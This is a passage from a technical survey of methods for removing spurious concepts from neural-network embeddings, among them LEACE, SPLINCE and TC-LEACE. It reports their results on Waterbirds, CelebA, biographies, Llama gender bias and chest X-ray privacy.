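DFR roughly matches group DRO on the pictures with far fewer labels and a few minutes of computation. However, average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. As with erasure, this trade-off is worthwhile only if the link between concept and label no longer holds where the classifier is used.

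*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) then examined why group DRO works. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% accuracy in the worst group, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After the last layer of both networks was refitted on balanced data, ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 91.1% against 90%. Neither group DRO nor the other robust training methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of the paper's six datasets. Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that group DRO had mainly found a good last layer.

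These embeddings still encode the background. A linear classifier could predict it from the embeddings of an ordinarily trained network with 91.4% accuracy in the worst group. So a concept can be easy to predict and still do little harm if the last layer gives it little weight. Erasure forces that weight to zero by removing the feature, while balanced refitting keeps the feature but stops it from helping to predict the label.

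Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski made a similar argument about domain shift in 2022. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the three found that ordinary training learns features good enough for a new domain, and that a last layer trained on that domain performs well. Training that layer requires labelled examples from the new domain, which people don't have when they use a detector on the output of an unknown generator.

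### The same labels, spent two ways

DFR scores 92.9% on Waterbirds and JSE scores 87.8%, but in different set-ups. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted DFR on held-out data with many mismatched birds, and report that reusing the training data works significantly worse. Holstege and colleagues used only data with the same correlation as the training set for JSE.

They did, however, compare JSE with several balancing methods under their own conditions, applying each to the last layer of the same fine-tuned networks. "Balanced sampling" draws the four groups equally often, and "subsampling" discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest.

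| Method | Waterbirds, 90% | Waterbirds, 95% | CelebA, 90% | CelebA, 95% | MultiNLI, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 | 83.3 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 63.4 |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 86.4 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 |
| Subsampling | 78.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 65.1 |
| Group DRO | 85.9 | 85.1 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 64.0 |
| JTT | 74.9 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 55.2 |

Balanced sampling, the simplest of these, matched JSE in the first column and beat it by three to five points in the others. Holstege and colleagues attribute JSE's decline at 95% to noise. With only about 240 mismatched birds in the training data, a background direction is hard to tell from a bird direction.

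JSE has an advantage when concept labels are scarce, because it can estimate the concept directions from a small labelled sample, remove them from every example, and then fit the task classifier to the full dataset. Balanced sampling can use only the examples with concept labels. With 500 concept labels, JSE did better on average on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but with 1,500 on CelebA, balanced sampling had better worst-group accuracy.

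JSE also clearly beat balanced sampling on the artificial embeddings, with 80.3% accuracy in the worst group at a ρ of 0.9, compared with 73.9%. The labels there are noisy summaries of continuous features. In terms of the bird photographs, balancing the labels would make land and water backgrounds equally common for each kind of bird, but among the water pictures, those with more water would still tend to show waterbirds. Removing the feature itself also removes this remaining correlation. A real concept with crude labels could behave the same way, though on the three real datasets this advantage didn't outweigh JSE's estimation errors.

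Last-layer refitting also has limits. Kirichenko and colleagues built pictures with an easy digit on top and a harder image below, and made the digit agree with the label in every training example. When the harder image was a car or a truck, refitting could no longer recover it well from the embeddings. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Erasing the digit from the finished embedding wouldn't help with the cars and trucks either, because erasure can't add a task feature that the network never learned.

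### How much Waterbirds still tests

Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on the general photographs of ImageNet, fitted a last layer on balanced data, and reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds. ConvNeXt, a stronger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0% without training on the Waterbirds training set and 94.3% after fine-tuning on it. Many of the kinds of bird in Waterbirds are also classes in that larger version. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

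Better pretraining also weakens the shortcut. With ordinary training and no concept labels, one ConvNeXt model scored 88.9% in the worst group, and a vision transformer from earlier work scored 89.3%. Both scores are higher than JSE's with a ResNet-50, so here, as with the detectors, a better encoder can help more than an erasure method.

Waterbirds is still a reasonable test of whether an edit can separate two known features, and Holstege and colleagues use it that way, but it is an easy test. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Linear edits work best when features add up this way. Hair and gender in a portrait are harder to separate, and JSE's results on CelebA were correspondingly weaker.

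Success with backgrounds is also weak evidence of success with other shifts. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet network on objects with randomly swapped backgrounds. It did better on new backgrounds but gained little on drawings and other renditions of the same objects, where the background isn't the main change. On satellite photographs, which differ in both region and year, Izmailov and colleagues reached at most 50.6% accuracy in the worst region by refitting.

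Recent work suggests that some vision transformers still use the Waterbirds background. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) changed how a small transformer distributes its attention, and accuracy rose on both groups of birds shown against mismatched backgrounds. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, traced which internal features drive a transformer's prediction and switched off the spurious ones, beating earlier methods by 11.0% on Waterbirds. These changes would have helped little if the networks already ignored the background. Pretraining seems to matter. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that DINO, which learns from unlabeled pictures, relied less on regions outside the object than the two other models it tested. Wang and Lu also chose Waterbirds as a main benchmark, because they could locate the misleading cue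 and replace it.

The other recent approach needs no concept labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, start from the idea that a strong spurious feature pulls mismatched examples away from their own class. For example, a waterbird on land may lie closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird. They use this to split each class into two groups, then average the groups with equal weight. They learn to rescale each coordinate so that embeddings move towards that average, which shrinks the spurious coordinates. Worst-group accuracy was on average 20% higher than with ordinary training.

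In their simplified model, the split works only if (2ρ − 1)B² is greater than 1, where ρ is now the share of examples whose labels agree and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core one. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature has to be only slightly stronger than the core feature. At 70%, it has to be about 1.6 times as strong, so a moderately strong spurious feature could go unnoticed.

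## Keeping the task signal while removing gender or language

While JSE protects the task by changing which direction it removes, SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE but changes where the edited embeddings end up, so that their covariance with the task label stays the same. Holstege and colleagues, including two of the JSE researchers, published it in 2025. The name is short for "simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation", and some versions of the paper call it SPLICE. SPLINCE kept more accuracy than LEACE when concept and task were closely linked. But the researchers proved that the two methods give identical predictions if one refits the final linear classifier without a penalty on large weights.

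### Three projections that remove the same direction

LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE all remove just s, the covariance between the embeddings and the concept label, and differ only in their range.

SAL (spectral attribute removal) is the oldest of the three. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, introduced it with these steps:

1. Compute the matrix of covariances between each coordinate of the embedding and each coordinate of the concept label.
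2. Compute its singular value decomposition, which gives directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how strongly they covary with the concept.
3. Project out the first k directions orthogonally.

They choose k by how quickly the singular values fall. *LEACE* proves that SAL achieves linear guardedness if k covers every direction with a nonzero singular value, and that SAL is then the same as mean projection for a concept with two values.

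On the GloVe word vectors, removing one direction with SAL left a linear gender probe perfectly accurate, and removing two lowered its accuracy to 50.2%. One mean projection had been enough to produce this drop. A likely reason is that the vectors were not centred on zero, in which case SAL's first direction mostly captures the average of all the words.

SPLINCE also uses q, the covariance between the embeddings and the task label. It looks for a matrix P that satisfies two constraints:

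Ps = 0 and Pq = q

The first constraint puts s in the projection's kernel, which removes the concept. The second puts q in its range, which preserves the covariance with the task. Holstege and colleagues proved that, among the projections that satisfy both constraints, exactly one has the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings. This projection is generally oblique.

For a concept and a task with two values each, the solution looks much like the LEACE formula. With m as the average embedding and A as the inverse of the embeddings' covariance matrix, it is

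r(z) = z − s · u·(z − m) / (u·s), where u = As − kAq and k = (sᵀAq)/(qᵀAq)

LEACE moves each embedding by an amount determined by its score on the concept probe, As. SPLINCE moves embeddings along the same line, but first subtracts k times the least-squares task probe, Aq, from As, with k chosen to make the score uncorrelated with the task label. Setting k to zero gives LEACE.

Suppose the task is to recognise professors' biographies and the concept to remove is gender. SPLINCE gives women's and men's biographies the same average embedding without changing the averages for professors and non-professors. LEACE also makes the averages for women and men equal, but if most professors in the data are men, it usually moves the professor and non-professor averages closer together.

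When sᵀAq = 0, the least-squares predictions of the concept and the task are uncorrelated. LEACE then already leaves q unchanged, so SPLINCE makes the same edit. If s and q point in the same direction, as they do in a clean classifier whose embeddings contain gender only through profession, SPLINCE has no solution, because no edit can both set a vector to zero and preserve it. If the two directions are almost the same, u·s is close to zero and the edit becomes very large.

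### Why the range drops out after refitting

Let P₁ and P₂ be two projections with the same kernel. Projecting twice with P₁ has the same effect as projecting once, so P₁ maps the difference P₁z − z to zero. The difference therefore lies in the kernel of P₁, which is also the kernel of P₂. It follows that

P₂P₁z = P₂z

for every embedding z. In other words, applying P₂ to the embeddings edited by P₁ gives the embeddings edited by P₂. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that P₁ turns them back. The two sets of edited embeddings are thus related by an invertible linear map and contain the same information.

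A linear classifier can absorb such a map into its weights. A classifier with weights w on the second set gives every input the same score as one with weights P₂ᵀw and the same constant on the first. Classifiers on the two sets can therefore produce the same scores, and fitting them with the same loss and no penalty gives the same predictions. The map does not depend on where an embedding came from, so the predictions also match on new inputs, and the two refitted classifiers have the same accuracy on any new domain, new population or smallest group.

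The two-feature example makes this visible. There, feature 1 is the concept c, feature 2 is the task label t plus noise, and the two labels agree in 90% of the training data. The covariances are s = (1, 0.8) and q = (0.8, 1). Each method reduces the embedding to the single number h = t + noise − 0.8c, multiplied by a fixed vector:

| Edit | Edited embedding | Mean squared change | Length of the covariance with t |
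|---|---|---|---|
| None | both features | 0 | 1.28 |
| LEACE | h · (0, 1) | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| SAL | h · (−0.49, 0.61) | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| SPLINCE | h · (2.22, 2.78) | 6.58 | 1.28 |

A refitted classifier can only choose a cut-off on h, so its accuracy on test data with unrelated labels is 82.8% in all three cases. SPLINCE keeps the whole covariance with the task, but it does so by stretching what is left, which recovers none of the lost accuracy. The stretch also produces a mean squared change about three times the 2.25 that would result from replacing every embedding with the overall average.

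Changing the kernel does help in this example, since giving the four combinations of c and t equal weight raises test accuracy to 97.7%.

The theorem doesn't apply to some classifiers, including frozen ones, which keep their old weights and so can't adjust to compensate for the map. In the experiment that scrubbed parts of speech from language models, all the later layers kept their weights, so the large difference between LEACE and SAL doesn't contradict the theorem. Shao and colleagues also warned that using edited inputs without retraining the classifier can hurt performance.

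The other exception is a classifier refitted with a penalty on its squared weights, a common form of regularization. The penalty reduces the classifier's reliance on small-scale features, which need large weights to affect the score. To give the same scores in the example, a classifier needs a weight vector 3.6 times as long after LEACE as after SPLINCE, and 4.6 times as long after SAL. This difference affects only the classifier's confidence when one direction is left, but with hundreds of directions, the penalty can shift weight towards those that SPLINCE has enlarged.

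Perfectly separable training data can cause a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Logistic regression then has no finite best weights, and the weights it has when training stops depend on the scale of the features. This may matter in practice because fine-tuning pushes a network to make its training labels separable.

INLP, RLACE and JSE generally have different kernels from LEACE, so the theorem doesn't imply that classifiers refitted after these methods are equivalent to those refitted after LEACE. For the detectors of AI-written text, though, erasing tree depth with full SAL instead of LEACE could have changed transfer only through regularization or numerical details of the refit.

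### Professors and toxic comments

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on two tasks in which they could vary the correlation between the task label and the concept. In the first, the task was to predict from the occupational biographies whether someone was a professor, and the concept was gender. They drew smaller training sets with equal numbers of professors and non-professors. Across these sets, they made professors increasingly likely to be men and non-professors increasingly likely to be women.

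The second task was to recognise toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the concept to remove. The comments came from a dataset built for rewriting toxic text in neutral terms. The experiment varied how often English comments were toxic, so that a classifier could learn to treat English as a sign of toxicity. Because the concept has three values, one for each language, erasing it means removing two directions from the representation.

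In both tests, the task and the concept were uncorrelated in the test data. The procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune an encoder on the task, using BERT for the biographies and multilingual E5, a text-embedding model, for the comments.
2. Apply LEACE, SAL or SPLINCE to the last-layer embeddings.
3. Refit a logistic regression with a penalty on its squared weights.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty on validation data.

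They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds for the biographies and five for the comments.

As the link grew stronger, SPLINCE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL. Those two methods removed a growing share of the covariance with the task. In the example, they leave 28% and 22% of its length. This loss hurts accuracy when the penalty is strong, because the fitted weights are then roughly proportional to that covariance.

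All three projections have the same kernel, so SPLINCE gave the refitted classifier no additional information about professors or toxicity. Its advantage must come from the penalty or from numerical details of the refit. A weaker penalty after LEACE might have produced much of the same gain, although weak penalties make overfitting more likely on small training sets.

### SPLINCE against no erasure

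Pont and Garth compared SPLINCE and LEACE with unedited embeddings on four binary classification tasks. They used frozen encoders that had not been trained on these tasks, compressed the embeddings to 128 dimensions and refitted a penalised logistic regression.

In Waterbirds, label and background agreed in 95% of training examples. The biographies were of surgeons and nurses, with gender as the concept and 88% agreement. For tweets, the task was to tell whether the author had mentioned another user, and the concept was dialect. For online comments, the task was to detect toxicity, and the concept was whether the comment referred to gender or sexual orientation. Agreement was 90% in both. In the test data, the task and concept labels were unrelated for every task except the biographies, where the link was as strong as in training.

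| | Waterbirds | Surgeons and nurses | Tweets | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, no erasure | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| Worst group, LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Worst group, SPLINCE | 13.7% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Accuracy, no erasure | 89.0% | 96.8% | 64.9% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy, LEACE | 85.7% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, SPLINCE | 85.7% | 76.5% | 65.1% | 67.5% |

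SPLINCE and LEACE were never more than half a point apart. Both did far worse than no erasure on birds and biographies, and slightly worse on comments. They improved worst-group accuracy only on tweets. Before erasure, the tweet classifier had low accuracy, and very low accuracy in its worst group, which suggests that it relied heavily on dialect, much as the MultiNLI classifier relied on exclamation marks.

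The theorem predicts this near-tie when the penalty has little influence. Pont and Garth had between 4,795 and 56,140 training examples for only 128 coordinates, so the refit had little need for a strong penalty. They also rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before refitting, which undoes some of SPLINCE's stretching. The experiments on professors and toxic comments used fine-tuned encoders and smaller versions of the original datasets, where a penalty could matter more.

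Pont and Garth's step for separating task and concept before erasure made a much larger difference. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 74.5% with LEACE and 74.2% with SPLINCE. The two erasure methods stayed within 0.3 points of each other on all four tasks.

SPLINCE doesn't prevent conditional leakage either. Pont and Garth fitted separate gender probes to surgeons and nurses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 98.6 on the unedited embeddings, 95.1 after LEACE and 94.6 after SPLINCE.

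### Frozen language models

A language model's last layer is a linear classifier over possible next tokens, and people who edit the model's embeddings usually leave that layer unchanged. The range of the projection can then directly change the predictions. Holstege and colleagues tested this on three Llama models by editing only the last-layer embeddings.

In the first test, the models continued short prompts about a person with a given profession. Each profession had two scores. The stereotype score was high for professions that people associate with men, such as plumber, and low for those they associate with women, such as nurse. The factual score measured which gender the word itself indicates, so it was high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to remove the influence of the stereotype while keeping the influence of factual gender.

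The researchers computed the log odds that the next token would be "he" rather than "she", then fitted a linear regression of these log odds on the two scores. The table gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he". A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 2 13B, stereotype | Llama 2 13B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
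|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.84 | 20.20 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.84 | 4.81 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 16.32 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.81 | 33.24 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods nearly eliminated the influence of the stereotype. They also pushed the factor slightly below 1, so a stereotypically male profession now made "he" a little less likely. SPLINCE pushed it furthest below 1 on every model. Factual gender had much more influence after SPLINCE than after LEACE or SAL, and the difference from LEACE was significant at the 1% level on all three models.

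But SPLINCE also changed how much the models used factual gender. The factor rose by more than half on the two Llama 2 models and fell by about 30% on Llama 3. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the embeddings and the factual score, but a frozen layer can still respond differently to the edited embeddings. In the two-feature example, the original logistic regression would give a score of 8h after LEACE and about 27h after SPLINCE. It would assign the same labels in both cases, but with much more confidence after SPLINCE. The increases on Llama 2 may have a similar cause.

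The second test used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two professions and a pronoun. The model has to pick the profession the pronoun refers to from 40 options. The correct answer fits the gender stereotype in half of the test prompts and goes against it in the other half. The researchers erased whether a prompt fits the stereotype and preserved the covariance with the correct profession. SPLINCE raised accuracy more than LEACE and SAL did on two of the three models, and the gain was particularly large on prompts that go against the stereotype. Those prompts resemble the mismatched birds in Waterbirds, so this is evidence that SPLINCE can help a frozen classifier when a familiar cue points to the wrong answer.

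The stretching is visible in an experiment on CelebA portraits. Holstege and colleagues chose 10,000 pictures in which smiling and wearing glasses were 90% linked, then applied the projections directly to the pixels to remove smiling and preserve glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them, which exaggerated the remaining evidence about glasses.

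### When preserving covariance is worth the distortion

Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE, even for frozen or penalised classifiers. They also leave open whether preserving covariance guarantees anything about the loss on the main task. Preserving it can't guarantee low loss on a shifted population, because q comes from the training data and includes whatever the spurious concept contributes. In the two-feature example, feature 1 has a covariance of 0.8 with the task label only because c and t usually agree. SPLINCE preserves that covariance, although feature 1 carries no information about the label in the test data.

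SPLINCE also puts the constraint on q ahead of keeping the edit small, so it can distort the embeddings badly. The risk is greater in the middle layers of a language model, because all the later layers have to process the edited embeddings, and SPLINCE sometimes fails there. The researchers suggest adapting the method to preserve the directions the model uses at such a layer. The same construction can preserve any direction except the one it has to remove.

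## Removing chest tubes from hospital X-ray embeddings

SPLINCE protects the task by changing the range of the projection, but this makes no difference to an unpenalised classifier after refitting. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, Haijun He and colleagues instead change the kernel, removing only the difference the concept makes among examples with the same task label. Their main case is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain air from the chest. The tube shows up on the X-ray, so the embeddings also reveal which patients have had this treatment.

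Chest tubes matter for transfer as well as privacy because pneumothorax detectors are known to use them as a shortcut. A detector that relies on tubes identifies patients who have already been treated and may miss those who still need treatment.

The X-rays come from CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a chest tube and 1,253 show both. 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The difference between these two percentages, β = 0.77, measures how closely the concept and the task are linked.

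### What the diagnosis already reveals

Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess fairly well whether a patient has a chest tube, which He and colleagues call imputation. Ranking patients by diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of ½ + |β|/2 for the tube, or 0.886 here. No edit to the embedding can prevent this inference while the diagnosis remains readable. Conditional leakage is what the embedding reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does. To measure it, the researchers compare images with and without a tube only among patients with the same diagnosis. The resulting conditional AUROC is 0.5 if the embedding adds nothing.

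If the embedding contains no information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis provides, no attacker can achieve an ordinary AUROC above 0.886. A higher score therefore proves conditional leakage, though leakage can also occur at lower scores.

In the two-feature example, an ordinary test can miss much of what remains of the concept after erasure. LEACE leaves only h = t + noise − 0.8c, which averages zero for both values of c. But if we draw two examples with t = +1, one for each value of c, the one with c = −1 has the higher h 98.8% of the time. Anyone who knows the task label can therefore recover the erased concept from h almost perfectly.

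### Why the two goals conflict

LEACE removes linear information about the concept over the whole population. An edit could instead remove it within each task label. A proof by He and colleagues shows that, when the task and concept are associated, any edit that does both also removes all linear signal about the task.

Let π₁ be the share of tube images that show a pneumothorax and π₀ the share of other images that do, so β = π₁ − π₀. Take any linear score on the edited embeddings. If the edit guards the concept within each diagnosis, the score's average depends only on the diagnosis. Call it g₁ for images with a pneumothorax and g₀ for those without. The score then averages

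π₁g₁ + (1 − π₁)g₀ for images with a tube, and
π₀g₁ + (1 − π₀)g₀ for images without one.

The difference is β(g₁ − g₀), which must be zero if the concept is guarded over the whole population. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so every linear score has the same average for patients with and without a pneumothorax.

Any method that achieves linear guardedness over the whole population therefore either destroys the linear task signal or leaves linear conditional leakage. SPLINCE always leaves this leakage when the labels are associated, because it is designed to preserve the task signal.

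Non-linear erasure faces the same conflict. If the embedding is fully independent of the concept but still informative about an associated task, it must contain some information about the concept among examples with the same task label. This can happen even when the task and concept are unrelated. Suppose the task label t and the concept c are independent fair coin tosses, and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone contains no information about c, but anyone who also knows t can work out c exactly.

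### Erasing the concept within each label

The covariance s between embedding and concept, which LEACE removes, is a sum of two parts:

s = [q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₀] + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(a₁ − a₀)

Here q is the share of images with a pneumothorax, and s₁ and s₀ are the covariances between embedding and concept among images with and without one. ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the average concept labels in the two groups, and a₁ and a₀ are the average embeddings. The part in square brackets comes from the covariance within each diagnosis. The rest points along the difference between the two average embeddings, and is nonzero only because tubes and pneumothorax are correlated. In the two-feature example, s = (1, 0.8) is the sum of (0.36, 0) from the bracketed part and (0.64, 0.8) from the rest.

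Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) computes s₁ and s₀ separately within each task label and removes both. It whitens and unwhitens the embeddings as LEACE does, using the covariance matrix of all the embeddings, but its projection can remove two directions instead of one.

This is LEACE applied to a concept with two coordinates, one for each task label, so it is the smallest edit that equalises the group averages within each label. Fitting it requires task and concept labels, but applying it to new embeddings does not.

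In the two-feature example, s₁ and s₀ both point along (1, 0). TC-LEACE leaves feature 2 unchanged and replaces feature 1 with 0.64 times feature 2, which adds no information. A classifier refitted after TC-LEACE is 97.7% accurate on test data with unrelated labels, compared with 82.8% after LEACE and 96.1% without erasure.

Giving the four combinations of task and concept equal weight works just as well here. In general, though, it removes only the average of the two within-label differences, while TC-LEACE removes both. TC-LEACE should also do little harm to a clean classifier's embeddings, because their within-label differences are zero apart from sampling noise.

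### Predicting the cost of ordinary LEACE

The theorem also shows where LEACE does its damage. The AUROC for pneumothorax compares images that show one with images that don't. Suppose that a linear score is normally distributed with the same spread in all four combinations of diagnosis and tube, and that a pneumothorax raises it by Δ standard deviations. Guardedness then forces the scores of tube images down by βΔ relative to the others. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the AUROC depends on which images have tubes:

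| Which image has a tube | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Both or neither | Φ(Δ/√2) |
| Only the one with a pneumothorax | Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) |
| Only the one without | Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) |

When β is positive, pairs in which only the pneumothorax image has a tube are more common than the reverse, so the losses on these pairs outweigh the gains elsewhere. In the two-feature example, where Δ is 4 and β is 0.8, these pairs make up 81% of the total, and their AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.714. One can predict the loss before erasing anything by estimating Δ from the unedited embeddings.

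### Results on the X-rays

He and colleagues used three frozen encoders: RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays; BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text; and the general-purpose DINOv2. They fitted the erasers and the pneumothorax classifiers on one set of patients, trained attackers on another and tested on a third. For each test, they chose either a logistic regression or a small neural network as the attacker. In the conditional tests, the attacker also received the diagnosis as an input. The table gives the AUROCs for RAD-DINO.

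| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier, images without tubes | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

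LEACE passed two common privacy checks, but the attacker still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, and the attack on new patients scored below 0.886, the score achievable from the diagnosis alone.

LEACE also lowered the linear pneumothorax classifier's AUROC by 0.176, of which 0.128 (73%) came from pairs in which only one image had a tube. The formula had predicted 0.146 for these pairs from the unedited embeddings. It overestimated because LEACE equalises the averages exactly only on the data used to fit it. The neural network's AUROC fell by just 0.021, which shows that LEACE had hidden much of the diagnostic information from linear classifiers without destroying it.

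TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the linear loss and left about the same conditional leakage to the stronger attacker. It did slightly worse than LEACE against a linear attacker, probably because the fitting data contained only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted and tested the erasers on the same embeddings, which removes the sampling error, the linear attacker scored 0.50 and 0.48 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE. The theorem predicts this remaining leakage after LEACE.

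The other two encoders gave similar results. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, and a neural attacker still reached conditional AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.73 after LEACE. SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear classifiers, as expected, since they share a kernel.

An older technique, orthogonalization, uses each image's own tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without tubes. It raised a neural attacker's conditional AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited embeddings. The average difference also includes differences in diagnosis, so subtracting it makes tube images easier to recognise once the diagnosis is known.

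### Pairs of facial attributes

A single medical case can't show how the effects depend on β, so He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA portraits, using CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE as encoders. The pairs ranged from almost unrelated attributes to smiling and high cheekbones, for which |β| = 0.684.

After LEACE, a linear attacker tested on new people scored 0.538 to 0.554 on average, depending on the encoder, but a neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903. LEACE left over 90% of the conditional leakage in every encoder, and the conditional AUROC was still 0.860 to 0.900.

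Linear classifiers lost little performance for most attribute pairs, but the loss grew with |β|. For pairs of images that differed in the erased attribute, the formula could predict the loss before erasure was applied, with an average error of about 0.003, and it explained 92% to 96% of the variation between attribute pairs. In the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations, this loss was 0.031 to 0.039, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of it. In the weakest third, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, TC-LEACE's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

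### What this implies for a new hospital

The X-ray experiment measured privacy and diagnostic accuracy at one hospital, so any conclusions about other hospitals are inferences. TC-LEACE should help with transfer because, in the fitting data, patients with the same diagnosis have the same average on any linear score whether or not they have a tube. If another hospital differs only in how often patients with each diagnosis have a tube, the average scores for patients with and without a pneumothorax should stay the same there.

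LEACE isn't stable in this way, because it balances the groups using the old proportions. In the two-feature example, once c and t are unrelated, h averages −0.8 when c is +1 and 0.8 when c is −1. A linear probe can then predict the concept again, even though the edit and the encoder haven't changed.

It is less clear that TC-LEACE would do better than no erasure. The images without tubes roughly represent a hospital where nobody has one. On these, the unedited embeddings had the highest AUROC, at 0.886, compared with 0.854 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE did reduce the advantage that tubes gave treated cases over untreated ones, from 0.063 AUROC to 0.033, but it made both harder to detect.

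AUROC may understate the benefit, because a detector that relies on tubes could rank untreated patients correctly and still score many of them below a threshold chosen at the first hospital. Testing this would require applying that threshold at other hospitals and comparing TC-LEACE with balanced refitting of the last layer, which uses the same labels.

### Removing the hospital or the scanner

Other researchers have tried to remove the identity of the hospital or scanner itself. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports that de Jong and colleagues could predict the hospital from the embeddings of nine out of ten pathology models with 93–99% accuracy. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that correcting finished embeddings reduced hospital-related errors but did not eliminate them.

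*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) erased site information from a frozen brain-scan model's embeddings and tested classifiers on hospitals absent from their training data. INLP lowered a site probe's score from 0.94 to 0.066, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ComBat, a standard correction that adjusts each coordinate's mean and spread for each site, lowered it to 0. But neither method significantly improved the prediction of sex or autism at a new site. For sex, balanced accuracy was 0.580 without removal, 0.626 with INLP and 0.616 with ComBat.

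Erasure did much more harm when the task was to outline brain structures. Removing the site directions from all five stages of the encoder reduced the overlap with the reference outlines from 0.84 to 0.18 at new sites, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 0.83. Rahbar concludes that the site directions also carry information about anatomy. However, the network that draws the outlines was trained before the directions were removed, so part of the loss may have occurred because its weights no longer suited the embeddings. Without erasure, a network trained on just two sites already reached 0.84 at the new ones.

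The gains were also small in *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to turn embeddings of prostate tissue into 3,840 features, then set to zero the features that best identified one of two scanners. They trained a classifier to predict relapse and tested it on four new ways of preparing or scanning tissue, all within one hospital's collection. Average AUROC was 61.4% with the original embeddings, 61.0% with 256 features removed and 62.2% with 3,500 removed. The last version kept only 340 features, so its gain may come partly from a simpler classifier. That version also did worse than the original embeddings on thinly cut tissue.

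A different test, closer to Waterbirds, changes the link between hospital and diagnosis. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained cancer classifiers on slides from two centres with increasingly strong links between centre and diagnosis, then tested them on slides from the same centres without the link. They averaged each classifier's accuracy over all strengths of the link. ComBat lowered this average in 34 of 48 comparisons, and the mean change across all comparisons was −0.63 points. It often raised accuracy on one breast cancer dataset but nearly always lowered it on another. Carretero and colleagues suggest that ComBat may remove information about the disease along with information about the centre.

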